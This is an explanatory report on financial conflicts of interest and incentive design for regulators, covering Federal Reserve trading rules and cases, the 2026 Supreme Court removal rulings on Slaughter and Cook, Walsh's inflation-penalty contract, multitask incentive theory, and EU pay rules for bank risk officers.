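A spouse may also receive and keep shares and options that come with a job. If the governor's husband works for an airline that pays him partly in stock, the household may keep acquiring the airline's shares. The policy does not cover a partner who lives with an official but is not married to them, because it counts only a legal husband or wife as a spouse.

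Officials may buy shares in small businesses, including family farms. They don't need to give separate notice of each automatic trade, such as a regular contribution to a fund. Federal retirement plans and traditional pensions are largely exempt. Officials can also withdraw money from education and health savings accounts during a blackout to pay urgent bills. For anything else, ethics officers can grant a waiver in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

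### One sale, from notice to disclosure

Suppose a governor joined the Fed with 500 shares in a manufacturer and decided in early March 2024 to sell them. The committee was due to meet on 19 and 20 March and on 30 April and 1 May.

| Date in 2024 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9–21 March | The March blackout prevents the governor from trading or giving notice |
| 22 March | The governor gives notice of a sale between 6 and 12 May |
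| 20 April–2 May | The next blackout surrounds the spring meeting |
| 7 May | The governor sells the shares, with approval |
| 6 June | The report of the sale is due, if the broker confirmed it on 7 May |

If the governor had given notice on 8 March, just before the first blackout, the 45 days would have ended on 22 April, during the second. The governor could then have sold on 3 May at the earliest, so giving notice two weeks sooner would have allowed the sale only three days sooner.

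Once the governor gives notice, later events cannot change the sale. The governor would still have to sell in May if the manufacturer announced excellent results in April, and could not sell earlier if the committee decided on 1 May to do something that would hurt the shares.

### Why delay works when motives are unknown

Advance knowledge of an interest-rate decision is valuable for only a short time. An official who knew on Monday that a surprise cut on Wednesday would raise share prices by 3 per cent could put $500,000 into a stock fund and make $15,000. If the official had to wait 45 days, the price would have risen before the purchase.

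The committee's meetings are normally six to eight weeks apart, and officials can neither give notice nor trade during a blackout. The delay is long enough that at least one scheduled meeting always falls between the notice and the trade, so the official has to commit to the trade before that meeting and cannot react to what happens there.

The one-year holding period makes quick bets even harder. An official who buys a fund because of something learned at work must hold it for a year, and may lose more from unrelated market moves in that time than they gained from the information.

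These rules can be enforced without proving why an official traded. The investigators could check that Clarida's explanation fitted his records and the state of the market, but they could not confirm that it was his real reason. Under the current policy, they would only have needed to check the dates. He would have had to give notice of his 24 February 2020 sales by 10 January, before any American had tested positive for Covid-19. He had also bought one of the funds on 31 December and would have had to hold it for a year.

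The policy would also have stopped Kaplan from selling options. It would almost certainly have stopped Rosengren from investing in mortgage companies, because the ban on agency securities also covers funds that concentrate on them.

Delay is less effective against information that stays secret or useful for longer. An official who privately expects the Fed to keep rates low for two years can still buy a stock fund and benefit. The restrictions mainly stop officials from profiting from what they know. They do much less about the effect of officials' decisions on their existing investments, so officials still have a financial interest in those decisions. A governor with $2 million in a stock fund gains $100,000 if share prices rise by 5 per cent after a rate cut, even without trading.

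### Checking what officials report

In 2023 the inspector general's office evaluated the new rules and made six recommendations. It advised the Fed to extend some of the rules to more staff, review disclosure forms more consistently, enforce consequences for violations, and check that forms were complete and accurate.

The most serious gap was that most of the Fed's ethics officers did not compare officials' forms with brokerage statements, so they could not detect unapproved trades. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General called this a "trust-based approach". The FDA had similarly trusted Lester Crawford when he told its ethics officials that he had sold his shares.

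The Fed revised its policy in January 2024. From 30 June that year, the strict rules also covered staff who regularly and materially advised policymakers on interest rates, including many of their special advisers. The Fed also decided to collect brokerage statements from all senior officials under the strict rules and from a random sample of other employees with sensitive information. The collection would not start before 31 December 2024, more than two years after most of the new rules took effect.

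### Raphael Bostic's managed accounts

Raphael Bostic, the president of the Atlanta Fed, tried to avoid conflicts of interest by knowing as little as possible about his investments. He left his money in accounts whose managers chose the trades, and shredded the monthly statements. He believed the blackout and disclosure rules did not apply to trades he had not directed.

They did apply, as Carroll (2024), in *Report of Investigation on the Closing of 23-0020-I*, explains. In early 2018 the Fed's ethics office had sent the regional banks guidance that investors in managed accounts remained responsible for every trade. The inspector general's office found four kinds of violation:

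- Between March 2018 and March 2023, managers made 154 trades for Bostic or his wife during blackouts. Of these, 60 fell in the voluntary blackout of spring 2020.
- Bostic's disclosure forms for 2017 to 2020 originally left out his trades, and the next two contained errors.
- For about a year from June 2021, he held more than the permitted $50,000 in Treasury bonds or notes.
- After preclearance began, he twice failed to trade in the way he had told ethics officers he would.

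The investigators confirmed that neither Bostic nor his personal advisers could direct particular trades. They found no financial conflict of interest and no evidence that anyone had used confidential information, but Bostic had still created the appearance of both. He could have spotted the violations at any time by reading his account statements.

Bostic could not choose his trades, so in that respect he was better protected from temptation than Kaplan or Clarida. But outsiders could not tell that from his trades, and he had never set up a formal blind trust. He told investigators that the Fed should ban managed accounts so that others would not make the same mistake. By August 2022 he had moved his money to an account whose managers had to follow the Fed's rules. He stayed in office after the report and announced his retirement in November 2025.

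### Adriana Kugler's household

Adriana Kugler joined the Fed's board in September 2023, more than a year after the new rules took effect. In October 2024 she disclosed that her husband had bought shares in Apple and the restaurant company Cava. She said he had bought them without her knowledge and had not meant to break any rules. Ethics officials told her to get rid of the shares.

In November 2025 the government released another disclosure, which showed many more trades. Veiga (2025), in *Now that she's retired from the Fed*, counted more than a dozen trades in individual shares during 2024, including a purchase of Apple stock worth between $100,000 and $250,000. Several took place during blackouts. The disclosure again said that Kugler's husband had made some of the trades without her knowledge.

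Banking Dive gives the dates of some of the trades. The household bought Cava shares a week before the March 2024 meeting, during the blackout, and sold them on 5 April. On 22 March, the day after that blackout ended, it bought shares in Southwest Airlines, breaking the ban on buying individual shares. It sold them the day before the next meeting, during another blackout.

Shortly before the July 2025 meeting, Kugler asked Powell for a waiver to sell forbidden holdings during the blackout, and he refused. She missed the meeting, which the Fed attributed at the time to a "personal matter". On 1 August she announced her resignation, about six months before her term was due to end. Fed ethics officials referred her case for investigation and later declined to certify her final disclosure. The inspector general's inquiry was still open that November.

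The Fed can discipline its officials but not their spouses, so a rule for spouses depends on couples telling each other about their investments. Collecting brokerage statements could reveal a forbidden trade sooner, but only after it had happened. Kugler's case also affected the board, because her departure gave President Trump a seat to fill a few weeks before he tried to fire another governor, Lisa Cook.

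### Kevin Warsh's $100 million sale

Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell in May 2026, is the richest person ever to lead the Fed. He and his wife, Jane Lauder, are reportedly worth more than $2 billion. As a nominee, he did not disclose the underlying assets of investments worth more than $100 million because he had signed confidentiality agreements with the funds. The Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff set out the objections in a report before his confirmation hearing in April (Senate Banking Committee Minority Staff, 2026).

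The Office of Government Ethics followed its established procedure for such cases. It certified the rest of Warsh's disclosure form and said he would comply fully with the law once he had sold the undisclosed assets. He agreed to sell some before taking office, including his stake in a private fund called Juggernaut, and others within 90 days of joining the Fed, including 58 holdings in a series of investments called THSDFS.

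The Democratic staff objected that the public could not tell what conflicts Warsh might have while the sales were under way. A Fed governor cannot own bank stock, but Juggernaut appeared to have held an interest in the parent companies of two banks, one in December 2024 and the other in August 2025. The staff also wanted to know who would buy his stakes, at what price, and what interest the buyers might have in the Fed's decisions.

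Warsh sold Juggernaut and several other investments before he took office, so those sales did not require a transaction report. He reported the later sales on 25 June and 6 August. In the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification* (2026), he stated that he had completed all the required sales and had stayed out of matters affecting the assets until he sold them.

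Derby (2026) points out in *Lastest Fed financial disclosures an exercise in contrasts* that government rules do not require officials to name the buyers of assets they sell. At a hearing on 15 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Warsh who had paid him more than $100 million just before he was sworn in, and whether it was a billionaire with business before the Fed. The Senate Banking Committee's *In Exchange with Warren, Warsh Refuses to Disclose Who Paid Him* (2026) quotes his answer: "I will fully comply with the Office of Government Ethics."

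Selling the assets ended Warsh's financial interest in them, but the objection about the buyer is still reasonable. Private funds have no public market price, so outsiders cannot judge whether a buyer paid too much. An overpayment of 10 per cent on $100 million would be a gift of $10 million. Nobody has produced evidence of an overpayment, but it would be easier to rule out if officials had to report the buyer and the price to ethics officers, in confidence if necessary.

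Warsh's household has continued to invest since he took office. Derby (2026), in *Fed chair discloses wife's transactions in pet-care investments*, reported that two filings listed transactions worth between $400,000 and $900,000 in August and September. Ethics officials approved the transactions, which involved funds run by a firm that Lauder founded. The firm invests in businesses such as a maker of insect-based dog food. The policy's exemptions for small businesses and for shares connected with a spouse's job could both be relevant to such investments.

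### The directors of the regional banks

The people who help choose the Fed's regional presidents face weaker checks. Each of the twelve regional banks has nine directors. Local banks elect six, and the governors in Washington appoint the other three, called Class C directors, to represent the public. Class C directors help appoint the bank's president and may not own bank shares. They do not have direct access to confidential information about interest rates.

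The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Strengthen Its Processes* (1 September 2026) found that the Fed did not screen prospective directors for conflicts of interest before appointing them, or tell them beforehand which shares they would have to avoid. Directors certified each year that they held no forbidden shares, but the Fed did not require them to personally review their own and their families' investments first. Nor did it require them to confirm they understood that the criminal conflict-of-interest law applied to them.

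Many regional banks also let directors who represent local banks help choose the Class C directors. Congress bars these directors from appointing a regional president, because the Fed supervises the banks they represent, but helping to choose Class C directors could give them indirect influence over that choice of president. The evaluation covered selections from 2021 to 2024, when the governors appointed 31 Class C directors. It made ten recommendations, including a fuller certification before appointment and every year after, and the Fed agreed with all of them.

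## Central bankers' tenure and pay: protection from dismissal, and the case for paying by results

The governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms on salaries set by law, and the president can remove them only for cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Fed but struck it down for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably for most other American regulators. Secure tenure and fixed pay shield officials from pressure but don't reward them for doing the job well. Some economists have therefore proposed paying central bankers by results, and New Zealand came close to trying it in 1989.

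### Terms and salaries at the Fed

Congress staggered the seven governors' terms so that one ends every two years. A president who serves four years can normally fill two seats, though early departures such as Adriana Kugler's create more vacancies. Governors who have served a full term cannot be reappointed, so most don't have to worry about reappointment. The chair is more exposed because the president may decline to renew the separate four-year term that comes with that post. Jerome Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026. He stayed on as an ordinary governor even though President Trump had threatened to fire him if he did, as Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court rules against Donald Trump*.

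The law sets the chair's salary at the top level of the pay scale for senior federal executives ($253,100 in 2026) and the other governors' salaries at the second level ($228,000). The chair earns about $3,000 more than a federal district judge, and the other governors earn about $22,000 less. Congress could cut these salaries, because the constitutional ban on pay cuts protects judges but not central bankers.

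The presidents of the twelve regional banks earn roughly twice as much as a governor. Each bank's directors set their president's salary, subject to approval by the governors in Washington. Most of these salaries have recently been between about $400,000 and $500,000, with New York's somewhat higher. Regional presidents serve five-year terms, and the governors can remove them but must give the reason in writing. A US president who won over a majority of the governors could therefore put pressure on the regional presidents too. None of these salaries depends on inflation, employment or how an official votes.

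### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018, and Alvaro Bedoya. They were the last two Democrats on the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. A statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these, and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

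A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, was against him. President Franklin Roosevelt had also fired an FTC commissioner without giving a lawful cause, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. It held that Congress could protect commissioners from dismissal without cause because the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. It added that nobody who holds office "only during the pleasure of another" can be relied on to stay independent of that person.

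Six Supreme Court justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be able to remove those who act for him. He argued that the first Congress had accepted this removal power in 1789, when it set up the government's departments. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), about the firing of a postmaster. Chief Justice Taft wrote that opinion and, a year later, *Tumey v. Ohio*, the ruling against judges with a financial interest in convicting.

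The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself and sues in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. Roberts called all of these executive powers. He also doubted that protected commissioners had ever been free of politics, because commissioners who don't have to listen to the president tend to listen to Congress instead.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution does not mention the removal of such officials, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 ruling to build agencies. She argued that decisions on matters such as nuclear energy and product safety should depend on expertise and the public good, not only on who is in office.

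Both sides expect commissioners whom the president can fire to follow the president's wishes more closely, and they disagree mainly about whether this is desirable. Roberts regards it as accountability, since voters then know whom to blame, while Sotomayor regards it as a loss of impartiality. The studies of American state judges support the prediction but cannot show who is right about its merits.

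The majority did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, which are not Article III courts, from dismissal. It also did not address lower-ranking officers or ordinary civil servants. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that the ruling may affect civil-service protections, which cover most NRC engineers and FDA reviewers.

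### *Trump v. Cook*

Lisa Cook joined the Fed's board in 2022, and her term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who led the federal agency that oversees housing finance, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before joining the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than 30 minutes later, Trump called on social media for her to resign. On 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal, the first time a president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

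Cook denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged her. She sued, and a district court ordered the Fed to keep her in office while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, but the justices refused by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

Roberts also wrote this opinion, joined by Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, and decided the case on a narrow ground. Shortly before Congress created the Fed in 1913, the Court had held that an officer with a fixed term must receive notice and a hearing before removal, so in Roberts's view Congress gave governors the same right. That right does not require a trial or a meeting with the president, and a written exchange may be enough. But Cook should at least have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, and a social media post reading "Cook must resign,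 now!!!" provided none of these.

The majority also rejected the government's wider claims that courts could not review a president's reasons at all, and that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence would count as cause. Cook argued for a much stricter test, which would have excluded anything she did before taking office. Roberts took a position between the two, requiring a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Otherwise, he reasoned, any past mistake could become a pretext for removal, and governors would have that in mind when they voted. This is close to Hamilton's argument for giving judges life tenure, applied to officials who serve a fixed term.

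On the same day that he ended protection from dismissal at the FTC, Roberts relied on history to explain why the Fed was different. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and both were largely free of presidential control. Hamilton had warned in 1790 that suspicion of political manipulation would destroy a national bank's credit.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, replied that those banks were corporations that did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks. He would have allowed the president to remove Fed governors at will. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and objected that the government had not challenged the Fed's protection. Sotomayor, who had dissented in *Slaughter*, also questioned why only the Fed should get a historical exception.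 Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for the exception, arguing that leaving the question open could destabilise the economy. His argument explains the exception better than the comparison with the early banks, but concern about consequences could also justify protecting other regulators.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the Court should have issued a brief ruling the previous autumn on the two issues the lower courts had addressed. He would have let the removal take effect in the meantime.

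The Court did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether such fraud would be sufficient cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could still define cause more precisely or remove the protection. Roberts made clear that Trump could try again if he followed the proper procedure.

### The second attempt to remove Cook

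By early August the White House had demanded a response from Cook to the allegations, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). In October it set up a committee to investigate them. Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). Roberts had mentioned a precedent in his opinion, the "committee of inquiry" that Taft convened as president before deciding whether to fire two members of a customs board.

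On 6 November Cook and the Justice Department jointly asked the judge to pause her lawsuit, Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. The administration has set the hearing for 14 December 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*. Her lawyer has said that she has "no legal obligation" to attend and will not do so unless the White House changes the arrangements, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*.

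Cook has stayed in office for more than 15 months since the letter dismissing her. Slaughter had the same kind of legal protection, but the Supreme Court let her removal take effect while she was still fighting it. For an official facing an unpopular decision next month, the right to stay during a dispute may matter more than the chance of being awarded back pay years later. Even so, Cook has had to spend much of that time defending herself, and other governors can see what may happen to them.

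### What the rulings mean for other regulators

The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service. These commissions include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where Trump had already fired Christopher Hanson. The heads of the FDA were never protected from dismissal at will.

Congress can no longer protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal just by writing "for cause" into a statute, at least if the agency makes and enforces rules for private companies. It could still use weaker tools, such as taking powers back from the agency or requiring a quorum before it acts. It could also require more than a bare majority of votes, which would give the minority some influence on a commission balanced between the parties. But a president could veto any of these laws.

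The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's note *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) expects sharper policy changes when a new president takes office. It also points out that many agencies Congress designed to be bipartisan now have only one or two members, all from the same party. Companies may argue in court that Congress would never have given an agency so much power without protecting its members from dismissal, so the power should go too.

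The rulings do not change the rules about regulators' shares and salaries.

### Walsh's contract: a penalty for inflation

Officials with secure posts and no money at stake can still make bad decisions. In one well-known economic model, even a central banker who wants only what the public wants produces too much inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the analysis in 1983. Carl Walsh showed in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) how a financial penalty could solve the problem.

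A simplified version of the model begins with the effect of surprise inflation:

y = n + a(p − e)

Output is y, and its normal level is n. Inflation is p, and the inflation people expected when they agreed wages is e. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. Each point of surprise inflation raises output by a points.

The central banker tries to minimise the public's loss:

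loss = ½[p² + L(y − n − k)²]

The first term is the harm from inflation. The second reflects a wish for output to be k points above normal, perhaps because taxes keep employment too low. L is the weight on output relative to inflation.

The banker acts after people have formed their expectations, and so takes e as fixed. Replacing y − n with a(p − e) and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the banker's best choice:

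p + aL[a(p − e) − k] = 0

But people know how the banker thinks, so on average they expect the inflation they get. Setting e equal to p gives inflation of p = aLk, with no extra output because nobody is surprised.

Suppose a is 0.5, L is 2 and k is 3. Inflation is then 0.5 × 2 × 3, or 3 per cent.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the banker delivers | Output compared with normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
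| 0% | 0% | 0 | 9 |
| 0% | 2% | +1 point | 6 |
| 3% | 3% | 0 | 13.5 |
| 3% | 0% | −1.5 points | 20.25 |

Zero inflation would be better for everyone than 3 per cent, but a promise of zero is not credible. If people believed it, the banker could cut the loss from 9 to 6 by delivering 2 per cent inflation instead. Once people expect 3 per cent, a banker who insists on zero will cause a recession and raise the loss to 20.25.

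Walsh's contract charges the banker an amount t for each point of inflation. The banker's best choice then satisfies p + aL[a(p − e) − k] + t = 0, and average inflation falls to aLk − t. A penalty of t = aLk therefore brings it to zero. In the example, t is 3 units of loss per point. If the banker would give up $10,000 to spare the public one unit of loss, the contract must deduct $30,000 from the banker's pay for each point of inflation. Allowing 2 per cent inflation when people expect zero would then cost the banker $60,000, which is more than the banker would give up for the improvement.

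The penalty still lets the banker respond to emergencies. Suppose an unforeseen oil shock would cut output by 3 points. In the example, the banker's best response is to let inflation rise 2 points above what people expected, which limits the fall in output to 2 points. The contract does not change this response, because the penalty is the same for every point of inflation and only lowers the starting level of inflation. Inflation rises from zero to 2 per cent under the contract, and from 3 to 5 per cent without it. Under a strict rule of zero inflation, output would fall by the full 3 points.

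This is the best argument against fixed pay for officials. The right penalty improves the average result without impairing their judgement in a crisis, and the argument does not assume that they are lazy or corrupt.

There are two main objections to the contract. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that it only moves the problem from the central bank to the government, which has no reason to collect the penalty if it wants higher output before an election. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he had not seen colleagues trying to push output above its normal level. If he is right, k is zero and the penalty is unnecessary.

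The size of the penalty is also hard to set because it depends on how much the official cares about money. A deduction of $30,000 might influence a governor who lives on $228,000 a year, but probably not one as rich as Kevin Warsh.

### New Zealand in 1989

New Zealand's inflation was in double figures for much of the 1970s and 1980s. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 made stable prices the central bank's main goal and required the finance minister and the bank's governor to agree on a public target. The first target, agreed in 1990, was inflation of 0 to 2 per cent by the end of 1992. The governor alone was responsible for meeting it and could lose the job for inadequate performance.

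Officials had considered linking the governor's pay to inflation as well. They dropped the idea largely because it would look bad if the governor collected a bonus for lowering inflation while unemployment rose. Lowering inflation was likely to put people out of work, and unemployment did reach about 11 per cent in the early 1990s.

Dismissal also left more room for judgement than a pay formula. The agreement allowed for events outside the governor's control, such as a jump in oil prices or a rise in sales tax, so somebody had to decide whether a missed target was the governor's fault. When inflation rose above the target range in the mid-1990s, the governor, Don Brash, kept his job.

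The Act also constrained the minister, because the government could override the target only through a published order. The governor could lose the job for missing the target but was protected from private pressure over interest rates. American for-cause removal has no equivalent arrangement. Fed governors lose no pay if inflation stays above their 2 per cent target, and Trump's case against Cook concerns her mortgages, not her record on inflation.

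Inflation in New Zealand fell to around 1 per cent by the end of 1991. It also fell in other rich countries whose central bankers faced no such threat, so the law can't fully explain the drop. New Zealand later moved interest-rate decisions from the governor to a committee, which makes it harder to hold one person responsible.

### Why flat pay can be best

The strongest theoretical case for fixed salaries comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered an employee with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. In their best-known example, a school can test pupils' arithmetic but cannot easily test their curiosity, so a teacher with a bonus for test scores will spend less time encouraging curiosity.

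Suppose a safety reviewer divides a 40-hour week between processing applications, which a manager can count, and looking for hidden faults, which the manager can't observe. Both tasks are essential, so let the value of the week's work be the hours on one multiplied by the hours on the other. On a flat salary, the reviewer gains nothing by favouring either task and follows the manager's request to split the time equally. The value is 20 × 20, or 400.

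The manager then offers a small bonus for each application. If the reviewer finds both kinds of work equally tiring, every hour spent looking for faults now loses the reviewer bonus pay. The reviewer therefore spends all the hours on applications, and may even work 45 hours instead of 40. The value falls to 45 × 0 = 0. Real employees care about their work and would not go so far, but a larger bonus would lead them to shift more of their hours to applications.

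A deadline can have a similar effect even if nobody receives a bonus. Since 1992 the FDA has had target dates for deciding on new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved shortly before the target date were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict the reported pattern if reviewers under pressure saved time by taking less care.

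In the model, flat pay works only if the employee will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The model also suggests that an employer who pays a flat salary should limit the employee's other ways of making money, because they would draw effort away from the job. This is a reason, apart from preventing bias, to combine fixed salaries with limits on outside work.

### Inflation targets and rare disasters

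Walsh's contract suits a job whose result is easy to measure, appears fairly soon, depends heavily on the official's decisions and covers most of what matters. Inflation meets these conditions better than the results of most public work. But the Fed's governors also supervise banks, and a large bonus for low inflation could lead them to neglect supervision. Holmström and Milgrom's argument applies when an important part of a job is hard to measure and competes for time with one that is easy to measure.

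Few jobs fit Walsh's conditions as poorly as preventing rare disasters. Suppose careful inspection cuts the risk of a serious accident at a reactor from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 200. Over a five-year term, a careful inspector has a 97.5 per cent chance of seeing no accident, and a careless one has a 95.1 per cent chance. If the extra care costs the inspector effort worth $50,000, a bonus for an accident-free term would have to be about $2.1 million to justify it. Careless inspectors would still collect the bonus 95 per cent of the time. A $2.1 million fine after an accident would create the same incentive more cheaply, but few inspectors could pay it.

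Dismissal has the same weakness. A careless inspector who worked for 30 years would still have a 74 per cent chance of never seeing an accident. If one did happen, it might result from a licence that somebody else approved decades earlier. And when a regulator refuses a dangerous design, nobody sees the accident that the refusal prevented.

Licences issued per month, by contrast, are easy to count, but paying for them would reward speed over care. Paying for refusals would reward rejecting safe designs, and a bonus for reporting few near misses would encourage staff to hide them. Flat pay is better for this kind of work, provided the employer can find people who will be careful without a bonus and can check how they reach their decisions.

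An employer can measure some of the hidden work, for example by planting faults in an application and counting how many the reviewer finds. That gives much quicker feedback than waiting for an accident, but a large bonus for finding planted faults would teach reviewers to look for the kinds that testers plant.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to some employees and hard-to-measure tasks to others. One employee could then earn a bonus for preparing applications quickly, while another received a flat salary to look for faults in them. The arrangement would fail if the first employee, or a manager with the same bonus, could set the second one's pay.

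## Risk officers in banks: control staff paid separately from the business they check

Banks employ risk, compliance and audit staff, known together as control functions, to check the work of colleagues who make loans, trade securities and sell products. A risk officer who blocks a large loan may cost colleagues their bonuses. Risk staff at AI developers are in a similar position when they judge models that their colleagues want to release.

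After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators told banks to set control staff's pay separately from the business they check, but did not require these staff to be financially disinterested. A large bank in the European Union may still pay its chief risk officer a bonus, and normally has to pay at least half of it in shares or similar instruments.

### The international standards of 2009

HBOS, a British bank that failed in October 2008, had risk staff in each of its divisions. Their pay depended on how well the division performed, according to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA. A risk officer who slowed the division's lending could therefore be paid less.

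The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, tried to end such arrangements. Its April 2009 principles require control staff to have independence, authority and pay that does not depend on the business areas they oversee. In September the FSB (2009) added more detailed standards. Under these, banks should set the pay of risk and compliance staff independently of other business areas and judge these staff mainly on the goals of their own function. Banks should also pay enough to attract qualified, experienced people.

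Other parts of the same standards give senior risk officers a larger financial stake in the bank. A substantial part of pay should vary with performance for senior executives and for anyone whose actions materially affect the bank's risks. More than half of that variable pay, for example, should be in shares or similar instruments. Banks should also make employees promise not to hedge, which means making a separate investment to offset their losses if the share price falls. A bank's chief risk officer may therefore have to accept shares in the bank and bear the loss if their price falls, whereas an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to sell any shares in a reactor company.

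The FSB wanted executives to share in the long-term results of the risks they took, which makes sense if the main danger is that they will chase this year's profit and leave the bank with losses later. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, and if a bank collapses, deposit insurers and taxpayers may bear much of the remaining loss. A risk officer who thinks like a long-term shareholder may therefore still accept more risk than the public would want.

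### The European rules

The FSB's standards are not binding, but the European Union wrote much of their content into law. Its Capital Requirements Directive, in *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, requires control staff to be independent of the business units they oversee, to have appropriate authority, and to earn their pay by meeting the goals of their own function. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, explains how to apply this in its guidelines on pay, which it revised in 2021:

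- Control staff's pay should be predominantly fixed. The guidelines do not give a minimum percentage.
- Any bonus should depend mainly on control goals. It may depend to some extent on the results of the whole bank, but not on those of the unit the employee checks.
- Banks should consider a much lower ratio of bonus to salary for control staff than for the business units.
- The board's remuneration committee should directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers.

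The second point also covers decisions that control staff take part in. If a risk officer helps decide whether the bank should sell a new product, the officer's bonus should not depend on how much the product earns.

Large banks must pay the heads of their control functions half of any bonus in shares or similar instruments. The directive exempts anyone whose bonus is at most €50,000 and at most a third of their total pay, although national law can be stricter. A bank can therefore give its chief risk officer a high salary and a small cash bonus, or no bonus.

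EU law also gives the head of risk management some protection from dismissal, because the board, in its supervisory role, must approve the removal in advance. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, goes further in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), recommending that the board or its risk committee approve the chief risk officer's appointment, pay and dismissal. If the officer leaves for any reason, the bank should announce the departure and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

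This protection is weaker than for-cause removal, because a board that disagrees with a cautious risk officer may approve the dismissal for that reason alone. But the chief executive has to persuade the board first, and the supervisor has a chance to ask questions.

### Two pay packages

Suppose two large European banks each offer a chief risk officer up to €800,000 a year.

| | Package that complies | Package that does not |
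|---|---|---|
| Salary | €600,000 | €400,000 |
| Maximum bonus | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Basis of the bonus | 80% control goals, such as reporting breaches of risk limits promptly; 20% the whole bank's profit | 25% control goals; 75% the trading division's profit |
| Who decides the bonus | The board's remuneration committee | The head of trading |
| Form of the bonus | Half cash, half shares | Half cash, half shares |

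The second package breaks the rules in three ways. Only half of the maximum pay is fixed, most of the bonus depends on a division the officer checks, and the head of that division decides how much to pay.

Suppose each officer refuses to approve a new trading product, and as a result both the trading division and the bank miss their profit targets. The first officer loses up to €40,000 of bonus. The second loses up to €300,000, and an angry head of trading could withhold the other €100,000 by marking the officer down on control goals.

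The first officer also receives up to €100,000 a year in shares and may have to keep them for some time. If the officer still held three years' worth at the maximum, or €300,000, a refusal that cut the share price by 10 per cent would cost them another €30,000. An American government employee with that much stock in a company could not normally work on its application.

A third package, with a salary of €750,000 and a cash bonus of up to €50,000 tied only to control goals, would also comply. An officer paid this way who owned no shares in the bank would lose nothing by refusing the product, unless the refusal lowered the officer's later pay or led to the loss of the job.

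### Powerful risk officers and bank losses

The main evidence on risk officers comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012). Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of the strength of each company's risk management in each year from six measures. Four were whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive officer, whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

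They compared this index with "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days, or about 12 days a year. When the index was one standard deviation higher, the next year's tail risk was 5.4 per cent lower in a comparison across companies and 13.2 per cent lower in a comparison of each company with itself over time. For a company with average tail risk, the fall on a bad day would be 4.4 per cent by the first comparison or 4.1 per cent by the second, instead of 4.7 per cent. Companies with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

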